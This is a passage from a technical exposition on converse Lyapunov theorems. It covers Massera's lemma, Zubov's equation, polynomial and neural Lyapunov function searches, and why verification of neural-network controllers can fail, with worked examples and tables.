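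We can also stop the sum after N terms and call the result V_N. One step removes ‖x_0‖² and adds ‖x_N‖², so V_N falls whenever the state N steps ahead is closer to the goal than the present one. For this matrix, five terms are enough, since every state is closer to 0 after five steps than it was at the start. Four are too few, because from (0, 1) the squared norm after four steps is 1.004, above its initial value of 1. Every exponentially stable loop has an N that works, because any N with ce^(−λN) < 1 is enough. *An Alternative Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Discrete-Time Systems* proves a converse theorem by constructing an explicit Lyapunov function for every globally exponentially stable loop.

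### Slower convergence and Massera's lemma

The sum of squares can diverge when the loop is asymptotically but not exponentially stable. In the loop x_{k+1} = x_k − x_k³, the quantity 1/x_k² grows by a little more than 2 per step when x_k is small. So x_k² shrinks roughly like 1/(2k), and its sum diverges like the harmonic series.

Giving small distances less weight fixes this. With fourth powers instead of squares, the terms shrink roughly like 1/(4k²) and their sum is finite. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives the continuous-time counterpart, ẋ = −x³, with an integral instead of a sum. The integral of x² along a trajectory is infinite from every start except 0. The integral of |x|^(5/2) is finite and equals 2√|x|, but its slope is infinite at the goal. The integral of x⁴ is x²/2, which is smooth everywhere.

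For a general loop we don't know in advance which power will make the integral finite, and perhaps none will. José Luis Massera solved this problem in 1949. His lemma shows that for any envelope that decreases to zero, however slowly, there is an increasing function α with α(0) = 0 whose integral along the envelope is finite. Because α is increasing, the same bound holds for every curve below the envelope.

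The full argument is short in discrete time. Suppose g is continuous and 0 is asymptotically stable, and take a closed ball around 0 that lies in the region of attraction. Let s_k be the greatest distance from 0 that any trajectory starting in the ball reaches at step k or later. We first need to show that s_k tends to zero.

For any tolerance ε > 0, stability gives a δ > 0 such that a trajectory that comes within δ of 0 stays within ε of 0 from then on. Every trajectory that starts in the ball comes within δ of 0 at some step, and because g is continuous, all trajectories from some neighborhood of its starting point do so at the same step. The ball is closed and bounded, so finitely many of these neighborhoods cover it. By the largest of their steps, every trajectory from the ball has come within δ of 0, so all of them stay within ε from that step on.

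Now choose α. The numbers t_k = s_k + 2^(−k) decrease strictly to zero, so we can set α(t_k) = 2^(−k) and α(0) = 0 and join these values by straight lines. Then α(‖x_k‖) ≤ 2^(−k) for every start in the ball, and the sum

V(x) = α(‖x_0‖) + α(‖x_1‖) + α(‖x_2‖) + …

is at most 2. It is continuous for the same reason as before, and it falls by exactly α(‖x‖) at each step. V is small only near 0, so a low enough sublevel set also meets the condition that trajectories stay in the chosen box. Every asymptotically stable loop with a continuous map therefore has a Lyapunov function near its goal.

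The proof uses both stability and attraction, the two parts of asymptotic stability. The equilibrium of the rotating system in the first section is attractive but unstable, so no single envelope that decreases to zero bounds the trajectories from all nearby starting points. That system also has no continuous Lyapunov function V, because if one existed, the equilibrium would be stable by Lyapunov's theorem.

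In continuous time V must also have a gradient, and a trajectory's sensitivity to its starting point may grow over time. Given any bound on that growth, Massera's lemma provides an α whose slope near zero is small enough to offset it.

### The theorems for differential equations and for maps

Massera proved in 1949 that if f is continuously differentiable and an equilibrium of ẋ = f(x) is asymptotically stable, a continuously differentiable Lyapunov function exists. In papers submitted in 1955, Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil each required only a continuous f and obtained a Lyapunov function with derivatives of every order. Massera assumed that each starting point has only one trajectory, but Kurzweil allowed several and took the largest value of the integral among those trajectories. Kellett adds that Kurzweil's result applies on the region of attraction, while Massera's is for global stability.

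These theorems are about asymptotic stability. An equilibrium that is stable but not asymptotically stable may have no non-increasing Lyapunov function that depends only on the state, even when the system doesn't change with time. Kellett notes that V may have to depend on time as well.

For discrete-time systems, Gordon published the first converse theorems in 1972. Jiang and Wang followed in 2002 with a theorem for systems with disturbances. They treat a difference inclusion, a rule that assigns to each state a set of possible next states, and they require all the resulting trajectories to converge. Kellett and Teel proved a more general version in 2005. For an ordinary closed loop with a continuous map and a globally asymptotically stable goal, it provides a smooth function V that lies between two increasing functions of ‖x‖ and satisfies

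V(g(x)) ≤ V(x)/e,

where e ≈ 2.718. So V loses at least 63% of its value at every step, even if the state itself converges very slowly.

This is possible because V can be rescaled. For x_{k+1} = x_k − x_k³ and |x| < 1, take V(x) = exp(−1/(2x²)), with V(0) = 0. Since 1/x² grows by at least 2 at each step, the exponent falls by at least 1, and V shrinks by at least a factor of e. A step from x = 0.1 moves the state only to 0.099, but V falls from about 2 × 10⁻²² to less than 10⁻²².

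Several tools for neural controllers search only for Lyapunov functions that drop by a fixed percentage at each step. This requirement excludes many valid Lyapunov functions, but because functions can be rescaled to meet it, it doesn't exclude any asymptotically stable loop with a continuous map, provided that the search allows functions as flat as the one above. It can exclude stable loops when the search is also limited to a template such as quadratics. In this loop, no quadratic drops by a fixed percentage at every step, because the percentage drop in x² shrinks toward zero as x approaches 0.

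### Zubov's equation and the whole region of attraction

The sum construction also shows how far the region of attraction extends, which a Lyapunov function near the goal leaves open. For an exponentially stable loop, V(x) is finite exactly on the region of attraction. Inside the region, a trajectory takes finitely many steps to reach the neighbourhood where the geometric bound holds, so the sum is finite. Outside it, a trajectory never enters a certain ball around 0, since it would then converge. Every term of the sum is therefore at least the squared radius of that ball, so the sum is infinite.

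*Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) proves the same for the integral in continuous time. It also shows that V tends to infinity at the boundary, because the time needed to come near the goal grows without limit as the starting point approaches the boundary.

An infinite function is awkward to compute with, so they compress it to

W(x) = 1 − exp(−aV(x))

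for some a > 0, with W = 1 wherever V is infinite. The saturated loop from the first section, whose region of attraction is |x| < 2, gives these values with a = 0.1:

| Start x | Steps until \|x\| ≤ 1 | V(x) | W(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4.83 | 0.38 |
| 1.9 | 6 | 17.7 | 0.83 |
| 1.99 | 12 | 39.7 | 0.98 |
| 2 | never | infinite | 1 |
| 2.1 | never | infinite | 1 |

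In continuous time, W satisfies an equation that the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov used to characterise the region of attraction:

∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is positive away from the goal. Zubov's theorem states that an open set D is the region of attraction exactly when some W and Ψ satisfy this equation on D, with W between 0 and 1 inside, zero only at the goal, and tending to 1 at the boundary. (Both functions must also stay above some positive value outside any ball around the goal.)

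The system ẋ = −x + x³ has the region of attraction |x| < 1. Liu and colleagues use the integral of x² and obtain V(x) = −½ ln(1 − x²), which is infinite at ±1. With a = 2 this becomes W(x) = x². The left side of Zubov's equation is then 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), so this simple quadratic solves the equation with Ψ = 2x². The set where W < 1 is exactly the region of attraction.

The factor 1 − W matters outside the region. The discrete-time counterpart of Zubov's equation for the saturated loop is

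1 − W(g(x)) = exp(ax²)(1 − W(x)).

Both sides of the equation are zero at x = 2 and beyond, so the equation has a solution on all of [−3, 3], even though no Lyapunov function exists on that whole interval. The solution also gives the region of attraction, so an engineer doesn't have to guess it.

This makes the equation a useful training target. Liu and colleagues train a network by penalising the squared error in Zubov's equation at sample states, then check the ordinary Lyapunov conditions with a solver. An exact solution would certify every level below 1, but they report that in many examples they could not verify levels close to 1, because the network is only an approximation and a more accurate network takes longer to verify.

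### Which neural controllers meet the hypotheses

A ReLU or tanh network is a continuous function of its input. If the plant's next state depends continuously on the current state and the control input, the closed-loop map g is also continuous, and the discrete-time theorems apply. Clamping the output to the actuator limits preserves continuity.

In continuous time, a ReLU controller generally leaves kinks in f, so Massera's 1949 theorem doesn't cover it, but the 1955 theorems do. The kinks can still affect a particular construction, the integral of a smooth function along trajectories. Liu and colleagues prove that this integral is continuously differentiable if f is continuously differentiable and the goal is exponentially stable. Without a continuously differentiable f, they prove only weaker properties. Kurzweil and Massera avoided such difficulties by smoothing the function after constructing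 it. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) prove in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* that a network can also approximate the Lyapunov function closely enough to serve as one itself, except on an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the goal.

Continuity fails for policies that choose from a short list of actions. In reinforcement learning, a network often computes a score for each action, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. At a state where two actions tie for the highest score, a tiny change in the state can switch the action. Impacts in the plant also break continuity. When a walking robot's foot lands close to a sampling time, a tiny change in the state can determine whether the recorded velocity is the one before or after the impact. *A Lyapunov based nonlinear small-gain theorem for discontinuous discrete-time large-scale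 systems* (Grüne and Sigurani, 2014) makes no continuity assumptions because many feedback laws produce discontinuous closed loops.

For some plants, the discontinuity is hard to avoid. Kellett gives the example of a tricycle that must reach a given position and heading. From some starting configurations the rider has to decide whether to turn the handlebars left or right, and no controller that varies continuously with the configuration can make that decision. For such a plant, the search for a Lyapunov function fails for a continuous policy because the policy doesn't stabilise the goal.

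### A stable loop without a Lyapunov function

A discontinuous loop can be exponentially stable and have no continuous Lyapunov function. Let the state be a distance x ≥ 0 from the goal, and suppose that the device has three commands: halve the distance, go to distance 1, and go to distance 2. The policy is

- halve the distance if x ≤ 1;
- go to 2 if 1 < x < 2;
- go to 1 if x ≥ 2.

This policy is strange, but it stabilizes the system. From 1.5 the state moves to 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Every trajectory reaches 1 or less within two steps and then halves at every step, satisfying the exponential bound x_k ≤ 4x_0/2^k.

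Suppose that V is a continuous Lyapunov function for this loop on a region that contains both 1 and 2. The loop takes any state slightly above 1 to 2, so V(2) is smaller than V at that state. Letting the state approach 1, we get V(2) ≤ V(1) by continuity. But the loop takes 2 to 1, so V(1) < V(2). These inequalities contradict each other, so no such V exists. The sum of squares still converges and falls by exactly x² each step, but it isn't continuous, because it jumps from 1.33 at 1 to about 6.33 just above 1.

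On the smaller region x ≤ 1, V = x² is a valid Lyapunov function, but shrinking the region does not always help. Suppose the switching pattern at 1 and 2 repeats at a quarter of those distances, at a sixteenth, and so on, with each visit to 1 followed by a move to 1/4. The goal is still exponentially stable, but the same contradiction arises at every scale, so no neighbourhood of the goal has a continuous Lyapunov function. Therefore, no converse theorem can guarantee a continuous Lyapunov function for every discontinuous loop with an exponentially stable goal.

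The three-command loop is also fragile. If a disturbance adds a billionth to the state each time the state reaches 1, the policy commands a move to 2 instead of halving the distance, and the state alternates between 1 and 2 forever. Any disturbance above zero has this effect, so a larger safety margin in the actuators would not help.

Model predictive control, a widely used method, can have the same fragility. It plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step, and applies only the first action of each plan. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) shows that with constraints on the state, or on the end of a short plan, the closed loop can be asymptotically stable with "absolutely no robustness". Arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the state away from the goal, even though the state remains well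 inside the set where the optimisation has a solution. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) gives further examples.

Kellett and Teel proved that a smooth Lyapunov function exists if and only if the loop is robustly stable, meaning that it stays stable under some disturbance whose permitted size depends on the state and is positive away from the goal. When g is continuous, asymptotic stability is always robust, so the converse theorem needs no separate robustness condition. For a discontinuous loop, a proof that no smooth Lyapunov function exists shows only that the loop isn't robustly stable. The loop may still be asymptotically stable in the model, but an engineer would be right to distrust it, because every real sensor has some noise.

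A discontinuous loop can still have a smooth Lyapunov function. For example, if the loop halves x up to 1 and quarters it above 1, V = x² works everywhere. One way to tell whether jumps rule out such a function is to fill them in, so that the next state at each switching point may be any limit of the next states from nearby points. Kellett reports that if all trajectories of the filled-in system converge stably to the goal, a smooth Lyapunov function exists on the region of attraction. The three-command loop does not meet this condition, because filling in the jump at 1 lets the state move from 1 to 2 and cycle between them forever.

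Discontinuity also affects the original theorem. Let x_{k+1} = (x_k + 1)/2 for x_k > 1, and x_{k+1} = 0 otherwise. The function V = x² falls at every state other than 0, yet a state that starts at 3 moves to 2, 1.5 and 1.25 and converges to 1 rather than 0. The convergence proof in the first section relied on V having a smallest positive drop over a closed set, but here the drop shrinks to zero as the state approaches 1 from above. A verifier for a discontinuous loop must therefore require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction, or by a continuous positive function of the distance from the equilibrium. *Lyapunov Functions, Stability and Input-to-State Stability Subtleties for Discrete-Time Discontinuous Systems* (Lazar, Heemels and Teel, 2009) covers the special care that such loops need.

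### Using a converse theorem in reverse

If a continuous closed loop has no Lyapunov function on any neighbourhood of the goal, then the goal is not asymptotically stable. A failed search doesn't establish that no such function exists, because that would require ruling out every continuous function on every neighbourhood, and no finite list of refuted candidates or templates covers them all.

Proving by other means that no Lyapunov function exists near the goal is no easier than proving that the goal is not asymptotically stable, because Lyapunov's theorem and its converse together make the two statements equivalent. The proofs of nonexistence given so far all start from the dynamics, such as the fixed point at 2 in the saturated loop. An engineer who has found that fixed point already knows that the controller fails from there and doesn't need the theorem.

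The construction also doesn't remove the need for a search, because evaluating V at a single state requires the entire trajectory from it, which Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid. Finite simulations can't replace the infinite sum without further information. In the saturated loop, trajectories starting from 1.999999 and 2.000001 have sums of squares of 79.97 and 80.03 after 20 steps. The first trajectory converges to the goal, so its infinite sum is finite, while the second diverges.

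To know that the remaining terms are small, we need a bound on how fast trajectories converge, such as the constants c and λ. But such a bound already proves stability. To use the truncated sum V_N, we only need to prove that every state in an invariant region is closer to the goal after N steps. For a neural controller, that means verifying N copies of the network and the plant in sequence, and we don't know in advance how large N must be.

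Kellett compares converse theorems to Shannon's coding theorem, which proves that good codes exist for a noisy channel but gives no method for building them. Engineers used Shannon's limit as a goal for decades. Giesl and Hafstein likewise note that converse theorems provide no general method for computing the Lyapunov functions they prove exist.

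## Lyapunov functions that exist but are not found

A converse theorem guarantees that a continuous or smooth Lyapunov function exists, but a program searches only the functions that fit its template. The search can fail because the template contains no Lyapunov function, because the optimiser never reaches one that it does contain, or because the verifier can't prove that a correct candidate is correct.

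After a failed search, engineers often enlarge the template, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial from 2 to 4 and then to 6. If the larger template also fails, the conclusions they can draw depend on which templates are known to suffice for which systems. Most known results concern differential equations ẋ = f(x) with polynomial f. A neural controller rarely produces such a system, but many tools search for polynomial Lyapunov functions, and even the simplest polynomial systems show how such a search can fail.

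### A stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function

Every stable linear loop has a quadratic Lyapunov function, so we might expect every stable polynomial system to have a polynomial one. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo found a counterexample in 2011, which Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, describe as arguably the next simplest system after the linear ones:

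ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y.

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that it is globally asymptotically stable. V is zero only at the origin and grows to infinity with distance. Its derivative along trajectories is

V̇ = 2x²(y − 1)/(1 + x²) − 2y².

Let s = x²/(1 + x²), which is at least 0 and less than 1. Completing the square gives

V̇ = −2[(y − s/2)² + s(1 − s/4)].

Neither term in the bracket is negative, and both are zero only when s = 0 and y = 0, which is the origin. V therefore decreases everywhere else.

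Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, use the explicit solution to show that no polynomial can do the same. From a start (x₀, y₀), the solution is

x(t) = x₀e^(−t) · exp(y₀(1 − e^(−t))), y(t) = y₀e^(−t).

Fix a number α > 1 and start from (k, αk) with k > 1. At time ln k, the factor e^(−t) equals 1/k, so the state is (e^(α(k−1)), α). Since V must decrease on the way, every Lyapunov function satisfies

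V(e^(α(k−1)), α) < V(k, αk) for all k > 1.

Suppose V is a polynomial of degree d. The right side then grows no faster than k^d. On the left side the second argument is fixed, so V is a polynomial in the first argument alone. That polynomial isn't constant, because a global Lyapunov function must grow to infinity with distance, so the left side grows exponentially in k. For large enough k the inequality fails. With α = 2, the squared norm fails at once, while the logarithm absorbs the growth:

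| k | Start | State at time ln k | x² + y², start → later | ln(1 + x²) + y², start → later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 4) | (7.39, 2) | 20 → 58.6 | 17.6 → 8.0 |
| 5 | (5, 10) | (2981, 2) | 125 → 8.9 million | 103.3 → 20.0 |
| 10 | (10, 20) | (6.6 × 10⁷, 2) | 500 → 4.3 × 10¹⁵ | 404.6 → 40.0 |

The same argument excludes rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials. An engineer who searched for a Lyapunov function valid on the whole plane at degree 2, 4, 6 and so on would fail every time. Each failure could come with a correct proof that the template contains no Lyapunov function, even though the system is stable.

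### The same system on a bounded region

The growth argument relies on starting points arbitrarily far from the goal, so it does not apply on a bounded region, where even a quadratic can serve as a Lyapunov function for this system. For V = x² + cy², the derivative is V̇ = 2x²(y − 1) − 2cy². Since y − 1 ≤ y²/4 for every y, choosing c > R²/4 makes V decrease everywhere on a disc of radius R except at the origin. This is why Abate and colleagues could find a Lyapunov function for this system on a disc of radius 100 using networks that represent polynomials.

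However, V can decrease throughout the disc without certifying the whole disc. The certified set is an ellipse x² + cy² ≤ ρ, and V decreases throughout it exactly when ρ/c < 27/4. The ellipse can be as wide as we like, but y stays below about 2.6 on it. To certify a starting point with y = 3, we need a different kind of function.

*Exponentially Stable Nonlinear Systems have Polynomial Lyapunov Functions on Bounded Regions* (Peet, 2007) proves that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists on a ball around the goal if f has n + 2 continuous derivatives, where n is the number of state variables, and every trajectory from that ball satisfies an exponential bound. The system above meets these conditions on every ball, since |x(t)| ≤ |x₀|e^|y₀|e^(−t).

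By Weierstrass's theorem, a polynomial can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set to within any fixed error. The proof needs a smaller error near the goal, because a Lyapunov function v for exponential stability shrinks there like ‖x‖². Peet therefore takes the second-order Taylor polynomial m of v, approximates (v − m)/‖x‖² to within ε by a polynomial q, and sets p = m + q‖x‖². The error of p is then at most ε‖x‖². A similar construction controls the error in the gradient, so p also satisfies the Lyapunov conditions when ε is small enough.

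Peet's theorem doesn't limit the degree of p, so a search can fail at any particular degree even when the system is exponentially stable. *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound* (Peet and Papachristodoulou, 2012) gives a limit for polynomial systems that satisfy ‖x(t)‖ ≤ K‖x(0)‖e^(−λt). If f has degree q, some Lyapunov function has degree below 2q^(Nk−1), where N and k are whole numbers that depend on K, λ and how steeply f can change. N and k are large when convergence is slow or the overshoot K is large. Even with q = 3, N = 2 and k = 3, the limit is 486.

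If no polynomial up to the degree limit for a given K and λ works, the system doesn't converge with that overshoot at that rate. It may still converge more slowly or with a larger overshoot, so even a long series of failures rules out only faster convergence and doesn't establish instability.

A semidefinite program tests whether a polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is a stronger condition than non-negativity. Both V and −V̇ must meet this condition, but Ahmadi and Parrilo point out that the 2012 theorem guarantees it only for V. The program can therefore be infeasible at the limiting degree even though the system converges at the stated rate.

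In practice, a higher degree often enlarges the region that a search can certify. Peet and Papachristodoulou tested degrees 2 to 10 on the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, whose region of attraction is known. Their estimates of the region improved as the degree rose.

### ReLU controllers with a kink at the goal

A tanh controller on a smooth plant satisfies Peet's smoothness condition, but a ReLU controller generally doesn't. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, extends the result to discrete-time loops in which a ReLU network controls a polynomial plant. On any closed, bounded set, a polynomial Lyapunov function exists, provided that some twice continuously differentiable function W satisfies

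W(x) ≥ ‖x‖² and W(g(x)) − W(x) ≤ −‖x‖².

Korda says he could not prove that exponential stability implies the existence of such a W. In fact it doesn't, as a scalar loop shows. Let the plant be x_{k+1} = u_k and the controller

π(x) = −2 ReLU(x) + ¼ ReLU(−x).

Each step changes the sign of the state, doubling its magnitude if the state was positive and quartering it if the state was negative. From 1 the state moves to −2, 0.5, −1 and 0.25, so it halves every two steps and the loop is exponentially stable. If W existed, it would decrease towards W(0) along every trajectory, and W(x) − W(0) would be at least x² for every x. W would therefore have its minimum at 0, and near 0 this difference would be close to hx² for some h > 0. But the step from a small positive x to −2x would roughly quadruple the difference, so W would increase instead of decreasing.

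No polynomial Lyapunov function exists for this loop on any neighbourhood of 0. Near 0, a positive polynomial behaves like its lowest-order term cx^m, where m is even, and the step from x to −2x multiplies that term by 2^m. Raising the degree therefore can't help. Yet a network with two neurons works:

V(x) = 3 ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Let V(x) be 3x for positive x and |x| for negative x. In one step, V falls from 3x to 2x if x is positive, and from |x| to ¾|x| if x is negative. The polynomials fail because the controller has a kink at the goal, x = 0. In the saturated loop, the kinks are at −1 and 1, and x² works near 0.

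Korda's own program searches a richer template, in which V can depend on the network's neurons and output as well as on the state. For the scalar loop, this template includes a valid Lyapunov function, equal to 9x² for positive x and x² for negative x. He warns that an infeasible result still does not show whether the loop is stable, and he uses an undecidability theorem to show that no algorithm can compute a sufficient degree from the plant and the weights.

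His experiments are more encouraging. He generated random linear plants with up to 50 states and controllers with up to 30 layers, and the program certified every stable loop with a quadratic V. But he built each plant from a matrix that shrinks every vector and then changed coordinates to hide this. These loops may therefore be easier to certify than those of trained controllers.

### A smooth system with no analytic Lyapunov function

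If convergence is slower than exponential, polynomials can fail near the goal even when f is itself a polynomial. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients*, build an example from the function

W = (x⁴ + y⁴)/(x² + y²), with W(0, 0) = 0.

Its gradient is (a, b)/(x² + y²)², where

a = 2x(x⁴ + 2x²y² − y⁴), b = 2y(−x⁴ + 2x²y² + y⁴).

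The system is

ẋ = −b − (x² + y²)a, ẏ = a − (x² + y²)b.

The degree-five part (−b, a) moves the state along a level curve of W, and the degree-seven part pushes it inwards. Together they give Ẇ = −(a² + b²)/(x² + y²), which is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the system is globally asymptotically stable.

It has no analytic Lyapunov function, even on a small neighbourhood of the origin. An analytic function is one that equals its power series near each point, as polynomials, sines and exponentials do. Suppose that p is an analytic Lyapunov function, and let p_k be the lowest-degree part of its series at 0, with degree k. Close to the origin the circulating motion dominates, so p_k can't increase along it. But this motion returns to its starting point, so p_k must be constant on each level curve of W. Both p_k and W scale as powers of the distance from the origin, so p_k = cW^(k/2)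 for some c ≠ 0. Squaring and multiplying out gives

(x² + y²)^k · p_k² = c²(x⁴ + y⁴)^k.

Two polynomials that agree for all real numbers also agree for complex ones. But at x = i and y = 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2^k c², which is a contradiction.

An earlier example by Bacciotti and Rosier needed an irrational coefficient, because the system has a polynomial Lyapunov function whenever that coefficient is rational. The newer system has only whole-number coefficients, so a computer can represent it exactly.

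### No general limit on the degree

Even when a polynomial Lyapunov function exists, we can't bound its degree from the number of state variables and the degree of f alone. Ahmadi and Parrilo prove this with two state variables and cubic equations. They start from a system whose trajectories follow closed curves and where no nonconstant polynomial stays constant along those curves. They then rotate the velocity inwards by an angle θ, which makes every trajectory converge to the origin.

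If polynomials of some fixed degree were enough for every θ, a sequence of these Lyapunov functions, suitably scaled, would approach a nonzero polynomial as θ shrinks to zero. This polynomial would never increase along the closed curves, so it would have to be constant along them. No such polynomial exists, so the required degree grows without bound as θ approaches zero.

They also give an example with two state variables and degree-seven equations, in which searches at degrees 2, 4 and 6 are infeasible and the search at degree 8 succeeds. The failures prove that no Lyapunov function of degree 2, 4 or 6 exists, because the polynomials involved are homogeneous (all their terms have the same degree), and every non-negative homogeneous polynomial in two variables is a sum of squares.

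A higher degree doesn't always mean a larger template. For another cubic system,

ẋ = −x³ sin θ + y³ cos θ, ẏ = −x³ cos θ − y³ sin θ,

the function x⁴ + y⁴ works for every θ between 0 and π, since its derivative is −4(x⁶ + y⁶) sin θ. But for θ between 0 and about 0.0267, no homogeneous polynomial of degree 6 works. Homogeneous polynomials of degree 6 don't include those of degree 4, so an engineer who failed at degree 6 would learn nothing about degree 4. A second failure strengthens the first only if the second template contains the first.

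### Rational, piecewise-affine and neural templates

Rational functions are enough for one class of systems that converge slowly. A system is homogeneous of degree d if f(λx) = λ^d f(x) for every number λ. Ahmadi and El Khadir prove that every asymptotically stable homogeneous system with a continuously differentiable f has a Lyapunov function of the form

V(x) = p(x)/(x₁² + … + x_n²)^r,

where p is a polynomial. When f is also a polynomial, a semidefinite program can find such a function once r and the degree of p are large enough. For a stable system, a search through larger and larger values will eventually end, assuming exact arithmetic. For an unstable one it never ends. Since the degree of p can be arbitrarily high even for cubic systems in the plane, there is no general point at which we can stop and call the system unstable.

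Hafstein's linear programs compute a piecewise-affine V. They divide a region into small triangles (simplices in higher dimensions) and treat the value of V at each corner as an unknown. V is affine on each triangle, so its gradient is constant there. If f is twice continuously differentiable, then V̇ at any point of a triangle differs from a weighted average of V̇ at the corners by at most a constant times h²‖∇V‖, where h is the triangle's diameter. The program requires V̇ to be negative at each corner by more than this amount, so a solution proves that V decreases along trajectories throughout the triangle, without a separate verifier.

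If the goal is asymptotically stable, a fine enough grid works. A smooth Lyapunov function then exists, and its derivative stays below some negative number on any closed, bounded part of the region of attraction that excludes a small ball around the goal. Interpolating the function on a fine enough grid changes the derivative by less than this margin, so the linear program has a solution. If the program is infeasible on one grid, a finer grid may still work, but we can't tell in advance from this argument how fine it has to be.

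The guarantee Zhou and colleagues proved for neural networks excludes a small neighbourhood of the goal, because V and its rate of decrease shrink to zero there and a fixed approximation error can exceed them.

For the degree-seven system above, no tanh or ReLU network of any size is a Lyapunov function on any neighbourhood of the origin. A tanh network is analytic because tanh is, and the system has no analytic Lyapunov function there. A ReLU network is linear along each ray near the origin, so by the same argument it would have to be a multiple of √W, but its level curves are polygons and those of W are smooth. If a search over networks fails on a region that includes the goal, adding neurons may therefore not help, while excluding a small ball around the goal could make the search succeed.

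### When training misses a solution

Training can fail to find a Lyapunov function even when the template contains one. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these failures to the shape of the learned function, in continuous-time methods that train a controller and V together. Since V̇ = ∇V·f, a state where ∇V = 0 has V̇ = 0 regardless of the controller. A valid V therefore has only one such critical point, the goal, but an ordinary network can develop others during training.

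In their scalar example the plant is

ẋ = u − x(x − P)(x − Q),

and the network has learned V = x² + sin²(πx). P ≈ 0.558 and Q ≈ 0.903 are the first two positive critical points of V, a peak and a dip. Suppose that the controller outputs zero for all positive x. Starts below P then converge to 0, but starts above P converge to Q. V̇ is negative at every positive state except P and Q, where it is zero. The training loss penalises only positive values of V̇, so it is zero for all positive samples and its gradient gives the optimiser no direction in which to improve.

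The controller u = x(x − P)(x − Q) − x would still work, because it turns the loop into ẋ = −x, for which x² is a Lyapunov function. A verifier would rightly reject the trained pair, since the trained controller fails when started from x = 0.6. But the rejection wouldn't show that the plant can't be stabilised or that the networks are too small.

PolarNet prevents extra critical points by setting V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖², where Ψ is a smooth, invertible network with Ψ(0) = 0. Zhong and colleagues tested it on a plant with two state variables, designed to exhibit the problem. With a standard network, training produced a V with several minima, and simulated trajectories did not converge to the goal. With PolarNet, the same training method stabilised the plant throughout the test region. They don't claim a clear advantage for certifying an existing controller. PolarNet uses only tanh, exponentials and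 arithmetic, so it is analytic and can't certify the degree-seven system near its goal.

In discrete time, extra critical points can be harmless because the state can jump past them. For the loop x_{k+1} = 0.1x_k, the same function V = x² + sin²(πx) is a valid Lyapunov function. Its value at the next state is at most (0.01 + 0.01π²)x², or about 0.11x², which is less than V(x) for every x ≠ 0.

### When the verifier cannot confirm a valid function

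A search can also fail when a valid function lies in the template and is easy to write down. Ahmadi and Parrilo construct a system with two state variables for which V = ½(x₁² + x₂²) has the derivative

V̇ = −M(x₁ − 1, x₂ − 1), where M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

M, the Motzkin polynomial, is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². V̇ is zero at three states besides the origin, but the system doesn't rest at any of them, so V still decreases strictly along every trajectory that starts away from the origin.

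A sum-of-squares program still can't confirm this. Matching terms shows that if M were a sum of squares, each squared polynomial could contain only the terms 1, xy, x²y and xy². The coefficient of x²y² in M would then be the sum of the squares of the xy coefficients, which can't be −3. Ahmadi and Parrilo also show that every quadratic Lyapunov function for this system is a multiple of V. The program is therefore infeasible at degree 2, even though the template contains a valid function.

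At degree 4, the program finds a different Lyapunov function that it can verify. Ahmadi and Parrilo prove that if a homogeneous polynomial system has a homogeneous polynomial Lyapunov function with V̇ negative away from the goal, it also has one, possibly of higher degree, that passes both sum-of-squares tests. They prove a similar result for systems with two state variables under a mild extra condition, but leave open whether such a result holds for polynomial systems in general.

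## Controllers with no Lyapunov function that still do not diverge

Most of the searches in the previous section failed on stable systems that have a Lyapunov function. Other control loops have no Lyapunov function for the goal, so every sound search fails on them, but they don't necessarily diverge. In each case below, no Lyapunov function exists on the region the engineer has chosen, yet the trajectories stay bounded.

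| Case | Test | Correct verdict | What an engineer can still prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is not an equilibrium | g(0) ≠ 0 | settles beside the goal | convergence to the nearby equilibrium |
| A small cycle surrounds the goal | g(g(x)) = x but g(x) ≠ x, or the same after more steps | keeps moving near the goal | every trajectory ends in a small ball |
| The goal is stable but not attractive | some V, positive except at 0, has V(g(x)) = V(x) near 0 | stays close but may not arrive | stability |
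| The region contains a second attractor | g(x) = x at another state, or a cycle away from the goal | fails from part of the region | convergence from a smaller region |
| The goal is attractive but unstable | the largest excursion doesn't shrink as the start approaches 0 | arrives, perhaps after a long detour | attraction |

### A goal that is not an equilibrium

Lyapunov's theorem assumes that the goal is an equilibrium. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, states the theorem only for a point that is an equilibrium under the policy, and Long and colleagues assume π(0) = 0 in their theorems. Training doesn't guarantee that the goal is an equilibrium. Suppose the plant is x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k + u_k and the controller should output −x but outputs −x + 0.01. The loop is then x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + 0.01, and every trajectory converges to 0.02 rather than to the goal at 0.

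No Lyapunov function exists for the goal at 0, because any candidate rises on the step from 0 to 0.01 and, by continuity, on steps from states very close to 0. But the function (x − 0.02)² falls to a quarter of its value at every step, so the loop is exponentially stable at 0.02. Control engineers call the gap between 0.02 and the goal a steady-state error, and *Adviser-Actor-Critic* (2025) proposes a way to remove it from reinforcement-learning controllers.

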